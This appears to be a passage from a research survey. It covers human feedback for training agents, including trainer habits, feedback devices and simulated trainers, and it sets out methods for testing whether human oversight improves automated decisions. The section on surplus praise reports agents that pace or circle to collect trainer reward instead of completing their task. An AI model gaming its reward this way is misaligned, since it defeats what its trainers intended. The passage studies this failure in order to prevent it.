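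Strangers are more representative, but some misunderstand the task or don't try. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to train a simulated robot in a grid. They removed three people for giving too little feedback. Two gave none, and the third responded to about 1% of the robot's steps, while everyone they kept responded to more than 10%.

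In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues tested 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, and dropped 63. Five lacked parental consent and three had never played the game. Most of the others had misunderstood the instructions, interrupted their relatives, or got stuck and alternated rapidly between reward and punishment. Exclusion rules like these work as attention checks after the fact, but they also remove many of the worst trainers, so the results may look better than a company could expect from all its clerks. A company could instead slip in a few claims it knows to be wrong and see whether the clerk objects.

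How trainers are paid may also affect their feedback. Zhang and colleagues paid theirs $20 a session, which rewards people for turning up but not for judging well. A bonus for a well-trained agent might hold their attention, but it could also lead them to look for whichever signals the algorithm responds to most.

Some trainers choose signals for their effect even without a bonus. One of Knox and Stone's trainers reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked, so his signals no longer showed what he thought of each step. Practice reduces early mistakes, but it also gives trainers more time to discover such quirks. Knox and Stone's trainers watched an instruction video, steered the robot themselves, and had a practice session. The museum team allowed no practice because they worried that visitors would tire of making faces. The trainers in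 the GUIDE study also had no training and were told only to assess the agents' performance.

The screen also affects feedback, because trainers can judge only what they see. Knox and Stone's robot turned its eyes in the direction of its last action and left wheel tracks, which made each step easier to follow. The museum's screen showed the score of every past game as a bar. The bars help a trainer notice progress, but they may also shift attention from how the agent is playing to its score.

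### Keys, sliders and a moving mouse

Two feedback keys are easy to learn, but a single press can't show how good or bad an action was. Paying a €480 bill without a receipt and overpaying a taxi fare by €3 would both count as −1. The version of COACH on the TurtleBot added up repeated presses, but these take time, and the agent has moved on to another action by the time the trainer finishes.

A single feedback signal can also mix different judgments. A threatening letter might get a missing receipt quickly and still be unacceptable, and a clerk who could give only one signal would have to choose which fact to report. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2018) proposed separate channels, in which people rate an action's effectiveness with a number and its social acceptability with a yes or no. The agent then picks the action it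 predicts will be most effective among those it predicts people will accept. The design assumes that the team agrees on what is acceptable and that every action is either clearly acceptable or clearly not.

When trainers compare two results, they only have to say which is better, so they don't need to keep to a consistent rating scale. Comparisons suit feedback given after the agent has acted. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparisons can't guide an agent in real time, because they require a large stock of recorded behaviour and two attempts to compare.

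For live feedback, Zhang and colleagues replaced the keys with a mouse. The trainer hovers over a window, and the pointer's position gives a rating at every step. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a follow-up study, gives the scale as −1 to 1. The system shifts every rating back by a fixed 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in the other games, although reaction times differ between people. The researchers chose these delays based on their own trial runs.

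The 50 adults in the GUIDE study knew nothing about the tasks or algorithms beforehand. They first took six short tests of skills such as reflexes, mental rotation and recognising a maze. They then guided agents in the bowling game and in two maze games, where the agent had to find treasure or catch an opponent. Each agent learned from the person for 10 minutes, then for another 10 minutes from a model that predicted the person's ratings. In both stages, the agent's reward was the rating plus the game's own reward, which in the maze games was 10 points for success minus 1 point per step.

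In the maze games, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same algorithm without a trainer, and they reached the same level in half the time. There was little difference in bowling. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat an adapted version of Deep TAMER in the maze games by up to 40 percentage points. This second comparison doesn't show how much the mouse helped, because GUIDE's agents also received the game's own reward, which Deep TAMER doesn't use.

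People who did better on the six tests tended to train better agents, and the two tests that involved mentally rotating or fitting shapes were the best predictors. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the overall relationship. But they print the correlation as 7.522, and correlations must lie between −1 and 1, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

### Reading the trainer's face

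People tire of pressing keys but keep smiling and frowning, so a camera might collect feedback without any extra effort from them. In the museum study, visitors spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. They came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends, and each person sat at a separate table facing a camera. Each had two keys for giving feedback, one worth +1 and the other −1.

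Li and colleagues told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, and showed some visitors a leaderboard that ranked the group's agents. But in every condition the agent learned only from key presses, because the researchers couldn't yet interpret faces reliably in real time.

After the sessions, they trained a neural network to identify from a two-second clip of the visitor's face whether the visitor had pressed the reward or punishment key. Each clip ran from one second before the press to one second after it. They always tested the network on people who were not in the training data.

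| Condition | Visitors | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Told that expressions count | 100 | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Both | 154 | 78% |

The network was most accurate with visitors who had both a reason to compete and a reason to exaggerate. For people with neither, it was right about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Telling people that their expressions counted made them move their mouths more, and the leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face.

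Even that figure covers only the moments when a visitor pressed a key. A system without keys would also have to determine whether a smile was a reaction to the agent, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people smile for many other reasons.

They also tested whether the predictions were good enough to train an agent by replaying the recorded sessions with the network's guess in place of each key press. In the condition with both influences, the agent scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 for an agent that learned from the plus or minus sign of the real key presses. In the other three conditions, the predictions were only a little better than random feedback. All of these scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points. The replay also used situations that an earlier agent had reached, so no trainer reacted to the new agent's own mistakes.

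Agents in the competitive conditions, which had a leaderboard, performed better at the end of training, and the benefit was largest among the best agents.

### The same step can earn praise or criticism

MacGlashan and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to test whether people grade on a fixed scale, as TAMER assumes. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. They were told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this from earlier training, and were shown examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After each step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats.

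The dog did not actually learn. On the first two walks, it behaved the way the researchers had described. On the third, it always took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step of that walk after seeing different behaviour on the first two.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

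The "bad" condition differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Individual ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations between 20 and 25, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants.

This is good evidence against a fixed scale, but the ratings don't match the advantage exactly either. If a dog has already taken the detour twice, a third detour is neither better nor worse than its usual behaviour, so the detour's advantage is zero. Yet people gave this dog the lowest ratings, perhaps because they were annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of feedback. The participants had also heard how good the dog was, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that label from that of what they saw.

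MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is useful because it allows strategies that animal trainers already use. One is diminishing returns, in which the trainer gradually praises an action less as the agent adopts it. Praise that follows the advantage fades in this way and reaches zero once the expense machine always asks for a missing receipt, so the clerk never needs to announce that training is over.

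Another strategy is differential feedback, in which people give stronger feedback for larger improvements or declines. If the machine has always paid such bills in full, the clerk would praise it more strongly for requesting the receipt than for paying part of the bill, to show that requesting the receipt is the larger improvement.

Both strategies cause trouble for a company that stores its clerk's ratings and trains on them later. The clerk may have rated a poor machine in January and a much better one in June, so the same action can get a high score in one month and a low score in the other. The company can correct for this only if it records which version of the machine the clerk was judging.

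### How surplus praise makes an agent circle

People often reward more than they punish, even when the agent performs badly. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts of both. This was true even of eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game. Knox and Stone also cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave rewards more often than punishments during the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst.

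Surplus praise is a problem if an agent tries to maximize its reward. Suppose the pacing robot from the earlier example starts five steps from its door. The trainer gives +1 for each step forwards, nothing for a step back, and an extra 10 for going through the door, which ends the task. Whether the robot earns more by finishing or by pacing forever depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Total for walking to the door | Total for pacing |
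|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 14.5 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 15 | No limit |

With a discount factor of 0.9 the robot finishes the task, but with 0.99 it gets more than three times as much reward by pacing as by finishing. Mild punishment doesn't solve the problem, because even if the trainer gives −0.5 for each step back, pacing still brings a total discounted reward of 25.4 at 0.99. TAMER uses a discount factor of 0, so the robot considers only the next reward and walks to the door.

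Knox and Stone tested this with reward models from 19 people who had trained the Mountain Car. With a discount factor of 1, none of the 19 agents using these models ever got the car to its goal within the 400-step limit, which is the worst possible result. At 0.99, 18 of them failed in the same way. All 19 agents collected more predicted praise at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, although they performed worse.

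Those people had trained an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have treated an agent that also maximized future reward differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained a robot in a grid with one of five discount factors. Success became less common as the discount factor rose. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was highly significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Each group had only seven to ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In 35 of the 42 reward models, the robot could follow at least one loop that earned more reward than punishment.

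The preference for reward was weaker in this experiment, where about two thirds of the trainers gave more reward than punishment, and weaker still in other studies. Museum visitors pressed the reward key 107,395 times and the punishment key 99,702 times, so 52% of their feedback was positive. In the 2019 grid study, the author who trained the agents gave TAMER feedback that was 75% to 82% negative. The balance evidently depends on the trainer, the task and how the agent responds.

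The danger remains even with a more critical trainer, because a single loop in which praise outweighs criticism is enough to cause it. In Knox and Stone's grid experiment, half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback created such a loop.

A designer can prevent circling by subtracting points for every step. GUIDE adds the trainer's ratings to the game's reward and uses a discount factor of 0.99, which could otherwise encourage circling. In its maze games, each step subtracts 1 point and the highest rating is 1, so if the system adds ratings on that scale, an agent can't gain points by circling.

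### What silence and praise mean

Trainers usually give less feedback as a session goes on. In the museum study, feedback increased early in the session and then fell sharply. People may stop because the agent has learned what they wanted, or because they are tired, bored or no longer hopeful.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Knox and others that helps separate these explanations. The researchers made the agent perform worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The trainers responded with more feedback, so at least some of them had still been watching and had stopped commenting because they saw less need to. However, the agents performed worse overall.

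If silence follows a pattern, a machine can learn from it. Loftin and colleagues developed SABL, the algorithm that estimates how often a trainer praises or criticises. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Loftin and colleagues' algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as a numeric reward. How much a machine can learn from silence also depends on the equipment. With two keys, silence is ambiguous. The virtual dog's trainers had to respond after every step, and the slider's midpoint meant "Do Nothing", so a neutral answer was a deliberate choice. With GUIDE's mouse, a trainer who looks away may leave the pointer where it was, so the agent keeps receiving the old rating. An expense office could avoid some of this confusion with a third button for "checked, no comment".

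Praise is also ambiguous, since it could be a reward that the agent should try to maximize or a message such as "that was good". MacGlashan and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They cite earlier work, including a study by Ho and colleagues, in which agents that treated feedback as reward fell into loops their trainers never wanted. A trainer who thought of praise as reward should notice that the agent gets more of it by circling than by finishing, and change the rewards. Diminishing returns also make more sense as communication, because there is little reason to repeat a message the agent has already understood.

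This evidence is indirect, and people don't always use feedback in the same way. The trainer who gave up on the reward key had started using punishment to move the robot. Some people can probably switch between uses within a session.

A single number is also a poor way to signal a new goal. Many museum visitors first taught Mario to run to the right, which is the quickest way to finish a level. Later they tried to teach more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. This meant discouraging the running they had praised earlier, and the agent's score fell. An experimenter who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that these people had become worse trainers.

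### Simulated trainers

Because human trainers are expensive and get tired, many researchers test their algorithms on simulated trainers. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that tests with only a few people can also give misleading results by chance. They first trained an agent to solve each task without human help, then used it as the trainer for a new agent. They could set how often the trainer gave feedback and how much of it was random.

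One experiment tested whether an agent learns faster if criticism comes with an explanation. The simulated trainer could say that another action would have been better, or that the same action would have been right in a different situation. In the expense office, the clerk would reject a payment and add that the machine should have asked for the receipt, or that paying would have been fine if a receipt had been attached. Agents given these explanations learned faster than ordinary TAMER agents, mainly early in training.

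A simulated trainer suits this question because researchers can repeat the test many times and change one thing at a time. But it can produce an explanation instantly, whereas a person needs time to think of one and may get it wrong, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

The simulation's errors are also random, whereas human errors often follow a pattern. Real trainers wait to see the result of an action before giving feedback, praise too much, lower their praise as the agent improves, and change their minds about the goal. An algorithm that copes well with random errors can still fail with these habits. Researchers could build some of them into the simulation, for example by delaying feedback by 2 to 4 seconds or reducing praise as the agent improves.

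GUIDE's second stage uses a different kind of simulated trainer, a model that imitates a particular person's ratings. It can reproduce habits that the designers didn't know about. But Zhang and colleagues assume that a rating depends only on the situation and the action, even though they acknowledge that people's standards often change during training. Once the person leaves, the agent may improve while the model continues to give it high ratings by the old standard. Researchers could check this directly by bringing the trainers back after the second 10 minutes and comparing their new ratings with the model's predictions.

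## How can a study tell whether oversight improves decisions?

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief on the draft of the EU's AI Act, describes two errors an overseer can make: failing to correct wrong advice and "correcting" advice that was right. A study that counts only the wrong advice an overseer corrects will make almost any oversight look useful, because it leaves out the second error.

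Let a be the probability that the machine is right. The catch rate, h, is the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the overseer notices and puts right. The false-override rate, f, is the share of its right decisions that the overseer changes to wrong ones. After the review, the right decisions are those that were right and survived, a(1 − f), plus those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − a)h:

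accuracy under oversight = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Oversight helps only if this is greater than a, which means that (1 − a)h must be greater than af. Rearranged, the condition is

h/f > a/(1 − a)

In the expense office, the machine gets 900 of 1,000 claims right. Suppose the clerk catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the right decisions. The clerk then fixes 40 claims and spoils 45, which leaves 895 right. The clerk is eight times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, but that ratio must exceed 9 for the review to increase the number of right decisions, because the machine makes nine right decisions for every wrong one.

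| Machine's accuracy | h/f must exceed | Highest tolerable f if h is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

At 99% accuracy, even a clerk who caught every error would do harm by spoiling slightly more than 1% of the right decisions.

This calculation gives every error the same weight. If each of the 40 fixes saves €200 and each of the 45 spoiled claims costs €60 to sort out, the clerk saves the company €5,300 a month before wages, despite lowering accuracy. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what counts as an improvement.

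### Why approval rates don't measure quality

Companies usually know how often their overseers approve the machine's decisions, because the software records every click. But that rate depends on both h and f, and doesn't reveal either one. A perfect clerk would approve 900 claims, or 90%, and fix the other 100. A clerk who changed 100 claims at random would also approve 900, but would fix about 10 errors and spoil about 90 right decisions, leaving about 820 right.

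Agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment in randomly chosen bail hearings. The judge's decisions matched the assessment's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, but the share of wrong decisions didn't change significantly.

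A low override rate could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is reading the claims. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which decisions were right.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A clerk reviewing a machine's decisions can catch more errors by objecting more often, but will then also object to more correct decisions. Signal detection theory, developed by psychologists, separates how well people can tell two things apart, such as a faint signal and noise, from how readily they report a signal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to oversight, where the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong.

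Suppose each claim leaves the clerk with some degree of suspicion. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the clerk's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. For the clerk with h = 40% and f = 5%, d′ is −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39. The clerk objects when suspicion passes a threshold, and moving that threshold changes h and f but not d′.

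| Readiness to object | f | h | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 17% | 908 |
| Medium | 5% | 40% | 895 |
| High | 20% | 71% | 791 |

With the same ability to detect errors, a clerk can raise the machine's accuracy or sharply reduce it, depending on how often the clerk objects. Accuracy is highest when the clerk objects to very few claims, even though this means missing more than 80% of the errors. A manager who told a clerk working this way to be more vigilant would lower accuracy.

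Even at the best threshold, this clerk adds only 8 or 9 right decisions per 1,000. Doubling d′ would raise the best possible gain to about 60, so it is worth giving the clerk better information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poorly designed interfaces, too little viewing time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training among the things that hide cues from overseers. If the machine were 99% accurate and d′ stayed at 1.39, the best threshold would add about one right decision in every 70,000 claims. That figure depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption, since it comes from the far ends of the curves, but it is clear enough that the gain shrinks as the machine gets more accurate.

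An overseer who objects must also choose the right replacement. If the machine pays in full and the clerk correctly objects, the clerk must still choose among the three other responses. Walter cites an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which explaining a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias, but their average decisions didn't improve. A study should therefore record both whether the overseer objected and whether the replacement was right.

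### Planting errors with known answers

To measure h and f, researchers need cases whose right answers they already know. They can have experts decide old claims with all the facts in hand, then give the clerk a mixture of right and wrong machine decisions on those claims. The clerk shouldn't know which are which.

Suppose the mixture has 50 planted errors and 200 right decisions, and the clerk fixes 20 of the errors and spoils 10 of the right decisions. The estimates are h = 40% and f = 5%, as before, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54% for h and from about 3% to 9% for f. The interval for the ratio h/f runs from roughly 4 to 16, and the break-even value of 9 is well inside it. After 250 claims, the researchers still can't say whether this clerk helps. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of f, which rests on only 10 mistakes, so adding more right decisions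 would narrow the interval for the ratio more than adding more errors.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If researchers plant obvious blunders, such as a hotel bill for €48,000, they will overestimate h. It is safest to use errors the machine actually made and to replace them when the company updates the machine, since a better machine may make fewer but subtler errors.

The error rate in a test can also affect how people respond. In the mixture above, a fifth of the decisions are wrong, twice the rate in the office. A clerk who notices this will probably become more suspicious and object more, which raises both h and f. Researchers can avoid this by planting errors at the real rate, but for a machine with 99% accuracy they would need 5,000 claims to include 50 errors. What they tell participants about the machine can also change how often participants object. In the experiments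 described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the human judges worked with an AI system known to be usually but not always right, which is closer to a real overseer's situation than a test full of mistakes would be.

### Machine alone, person alone, both together

With h, f and a, a study can compare the overseen machine with the machine alone. It can't show whether the company needed the machine, because that requires decisions people made without it. The full comparison has three arms: the machine alone, the person alone, and both together.

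In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) recruited 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release. Each participant judged 50 defendants, giving each one a risk between 0% and 100% in steps of 10. The score was 1 minus the squared error, so predicting 30% for someone who kept to the terms earned 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. One group had no help. Another group made a prediction, always saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own.

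| Arm | Average score |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.719 |
| People who always saw the algorithm's prediction | 0.770 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 |

The algorithm improved people's predictions, but the court would have got still better ones by leaving the people out. The experiment would look like a success without the last row, which shows how well the algorithm did alone. Without the first row, it would look as if people only made the predictions worse. That would hide the algorithm's benefit to them, which matters wherever the law says that a person must decide. If researchers had tested only the people alone and the algorithm alone, they might have guessed that the two together would beat both.

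*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) uses "weak synergy" for a combination that beats the person alone, and "strong synergy" for one that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Strong synergy is the same as complementarity. Noti and Chen's always-advised group shows only weak synergy. Weak synergy is irrelevant to a company that already lets the machine decide and is considering adding an overseer, because the alternative is the machine alone.

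The machine-alone arm often takes little extra work, because the office can record the machine's decision before the clerk handles the claim, and an auditor can later judge both versions. Walter proposes this kind of test for high-risk systems, comparing the actual outcomes under oversight with those that would have followed without intervention. The person-alone arm is harder, because clerks who have seen the machine's answer can't forget it. The office can get both decisions from one person by asking clerks to decide first and then showing them the answer. But this changes the process, since people who have already committed to an answer may use advice differently from people who see it straight away.

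Researchers should also assign the arms at random. Suppose the clerk reviews only the 200 most suspicious claims and raises the share decided correctly from the machine's 60% to 70%. The machine got 97.5% of the other 800 right, so comparing reviewed claims with unreviewed ones would make the review look harmful even though it improved accuracy. Comparing the months before and after a company introduces oversight is less misleading, but the company may have changed its travel rules or software at the same time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds a mixture of laboratory experiments and observational studies, many of them before-and-after comparisons. It describes the Dane County trial as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges.

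### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

An auditor can reopen an expense claim and work out what the right response was, but many other decisions remove the evidence needed to judge them. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome.

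Noti and Chen avoided the problem by using only defendants whom courts had released, so they knew what each one did afterward. Their results therefore apply to people whom a judge had already thought safe enough to release, and may not hold for those who were detained.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare two study arms without knowing the missing outcomes. For example, a bank might randomly assign 2,000 applicants either to an officer working alone or to one who sees a machine's recommendation.

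| | Officer alone | Officer with machine |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans repaid | 600 | 640 |
| Loans not repaid | 100 | 120 |
| Refusals | 300 | 240 |

The bank can't count how many refused applicants would have repaid. But random assignment means the two groups should contain about the same number of good applicants, G. The officer alone wrongly refused G − 600 of them, and the officer with the machine wrongly refused G − 640. Whatever G is, the machine's recommendations prevented 40 wrong refusals. They also led to 20 more bad loans, so there were 20 fewer errors in total. The error rates remain unknown because they depend on G. For the officer alone, the rate could be anywhere from 14% to 38%.

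The same method also works when the two errors have different costs. If ℓ is the cost of a wrong refusal relative to that of a bad loan, the change in total cost is 20 − 40ℓ. The machine therefore lowers total cost if a wrong refusal costs more than half as much as a bad loan, and raises it if a wrong refusal costs less than that. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest reporting the range of ℓ for which the data favour each arm, so that readers can apply their own value. An ordinary comparison of outcomes would show only that defaults went up.

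In the bail trial, a decision was wrong if the judge released someone without cash bail who then missed a court date or was involved in a new crime, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither. Three features of the design support comparing decisions made with and without the recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of the 1,891 cases. The arrested person didn't know whether the judge had seen it, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. The analysis covered only first arrests, to make it more plausible that one case didn't influence the next.

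The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so it is harder to estimate how many errors the algorithm would have made by itself. In the bank example, suppose the algorithm would have refused 30 people who got loans from the unaided officer, of whom 20 repaid and 10 didn't. Refusing them would add 20 errors and remove 10, a net increase of 10. Suppose it would also have lent to 50 people whom the officer refused. Nobody knows how many of those 50 would have repaid, so the algorithm could have made anywhere from 40 fewer errors than the officer to 60 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues use both arms of the trial to derive the tightest such bounds that the data allow.

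The bounds are most useful when the machine rarely approves a case that the person rejects. In the 943 hearings where the judge didn't see the assessment, the judge demanded cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation in only 89 cases. In another 195, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge didn't demand it, and the outcomes of those cases are known. This is why the trial could show that the algorithm alone would have demanded cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, even though the trial had no algorithm-only arm.

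One weakness of this method is that it judges a decision only by what would happen if the person were released without cash bail. Demanding bail from someone who goes on to commit a crime anyway counts as right, although it prevented nothing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper by Kosuke Imai and others on the same trial, developed a more detailed approach. As Ben-Michael and colleagues describe it, this approach divides people into those who would misbehave only if released, those who would misbehave either way, and those who wouldn't misbehave in either case. It then estimates how the recommendation changes the decision for each group. These estimates are closer to what a court wants to know, but they require stronger assumptions because nobody can observe which group a person belongs to.

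### Overseers who never find out

Missing outcomes can mislead the overseer as well as the researcher. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that an experienced overseer may never learn whether the machine's judgement is better than their own.

In the model, a doctor uses a machine's opinion to help decide whether to biopsy each patient. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, and assigns a probability to each possibility. They combine the machine's opinion with their own, giving the machine more weight the more they trust it, and perform a biopsy if disease seems likely enough. The result shows whether the machine was right, and the doctor updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Without a biopsy there is no result, so the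 doctor's trust stays the same.

Suppose 10% of patients are ill. A better machine would flag 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, a worse machine would flag 70% and 30%, and the doctor's own judgement falls in between. The machine is the better kind, and the doctor trusts it enough to follow it. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy. Each confirmed illness multiplies the doctor's odds that the machine is the better kind by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while each false alarm divides them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. The doctor's trust therefore falls, even though the machine is performing as the better kind should. The doctor gives it no credit for the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared, because nobody biopsied them.

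Once trust is low enough, the doctor returns to their own judgement and performs biopsies on some patients whom the machine would have cleared. Many of these turn out to be healthy, so the machine gets credit for its all-clears and trust recovers. Then the doctor follows the machine again and the cycle restarts. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that it never ends if acting is right in too few cases. The limit, p, is where confirmed illnesses and false alarms balance:

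p × 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) = (1 − p) × 0.1 × log(0.3/0.1)

With these numbers, p is about 33%. If more than that share of patients are ill, the doctor eventually comes to trust the better machine for good.

When acting is usually right, people risk trusting a machine too much. Suppose 80% of loan applicants would repay, and the bank's machine is the worse kind. Out of 1,000 applicants, it approves 560 who repay and 60 who don't. The successes outnumber the failures, so an officer who follows the machine trusts it more and more. The officer never learns that the machine also turned away 240 applicants who would have repaid, because they borrow elsewhere. Depending on chance, the officer ends up certain either that the machine is the worse kind, which is true, or that it is the better kind, which is false.

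The doctor and the officer have no prejudice for or against machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' business school, stresses that people may keep overriding a good algorithm even if they have no inherent mistrust of it. A study therefore can't treat an overseer's confidence in a machine, or years of experience with it, as evidence of the machine's quality.

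This is a model, not an experiment, and its overseer ignores how many patients each machine flags. The better machine would flag 180 of the 1,000 patients and the worse one 340, so a doctor could tell them apart by counting the alarms, without any biopsies. But real doctors don't know these rates so exactly, and it seems plausible that they too learn mainly from cases with a visible result.

The obvious remedy is to obtain some of the missing outcomes. A bank could lend small amounts to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but a hospital can't biopsy people it believes to be healthy. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that people judge their own accuracy and the AI's better if they learn the correct answer after each case. Walter also recommends such feedback, particularly where the task, the algorithm and the people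 stay the same. But if overseers never get this feedback at work, a study that provides it will probably make oversight look better than it is.

### Assigning claims or assigning clerks

Overseers change with experience, so it matters whether researchers randomise individual decisions or individual overseers. If they randomise whether a clerk sees the machine's recommendation on each claim, every clerk contributes to both arms, and differences in skill between clerks cancel out. But clerks carry over what they learn on assisted claims to unassisted ones.

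Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They define four effects that a trial could measure. Suppose, for example, that clerks make the final decisions and are in their tenth week.

| Clerk's experience | Right decisions in week ten |
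|---|---|
| Has never seen recommendations | 85% |
| Sees them for the first time | 90% |
| Has seen them for ten weeks | 87% |
| Had them until now, then lost them | 80% |

The immediate effect is 90 − 85 = +5 percentage points. The habituation effect is 87 − 90 = −3, perhaps because clerks have stopped checking. These add up to the global effect, +2, which is what the company gains from using the machine all the time. The skilling effect is 80 − 85 = −5, so clerks have got worse at working without the machine.

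If a trial reported only the +2, the company might drop the machine because its benefit looks modest. If the company also knew that the benefit started at +5, it would have reason to keep the machine and find out why clerks stopped checking. A trial that randomised by claim could be more misleading. If clerks became as dependent as in the table, it would compare 87% on assisted claims with 80% on unassisted ones and report a gain of 7 points, more than three times the true figure. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased answers when clerks grow complacent, tire of alerts, or even gradually learn how far to trust the machine.

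One proposed design randomises people into groups that always have the machine, never have it, start using it at different times, or lose it at different times. This design can measure all four effects, but its estimates are less precise. If researchers want only the global effect, it can be more efficient to give half of the people the machine throughout and never give it to the rest.

The bail trial randomised by case. The Imai team found no sign that earlier cases influenced later ones, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an influence.

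### How many decisions a study needs

Suppose researchers expect oversight to raise accuracy from 80% to 85%. By the usual convention, they want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. For two separate groups of decisions, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.85, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 decisions per arm.

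This assumes that the decisions are independent, as if a different person made each one. In practice, each participant makes many decisions, and a careful person tends to be careful throughout. If each person makes m decisions, and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is ρ, researchers who assign whole people to arms must multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 2,600 decisions per arm, from about 130 people. With 200 decisions per person, it would still need about 94 people per arm. Collecting even more decisions from each person would not bring that below 90, so a company with two claims clerks can't run this study.

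Smaller effects require far larger studies. The clerk who turned 900 right decisions into 895 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. To detect that by comparing reviewed claims with a separate set of unreviewed ones, the office would need about 58,000 claims in each group, even if the claims were independent. Comparing the machine's original decision with the final one on the same claim would require only about 27,000 claims, each with a verified right answer, because only the claims that the clerk changed would affect the comparison. At 1,000 claims a month, the study would take more than two years, and its result would apply only to that clerk and that version of the machine.

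## Does human oversight make decisions more accurate or fairer?

In most experiments, people who see a machine's advice make better decisions than people who work alone. But when the machine is clearly more accurate than they are, their decisions are usually worse than the machine's own. People do better than the machine in some settings, mainly where they notice something it missed. Researchers have measured effects on fairness less often, and the results are mostly discouraging.

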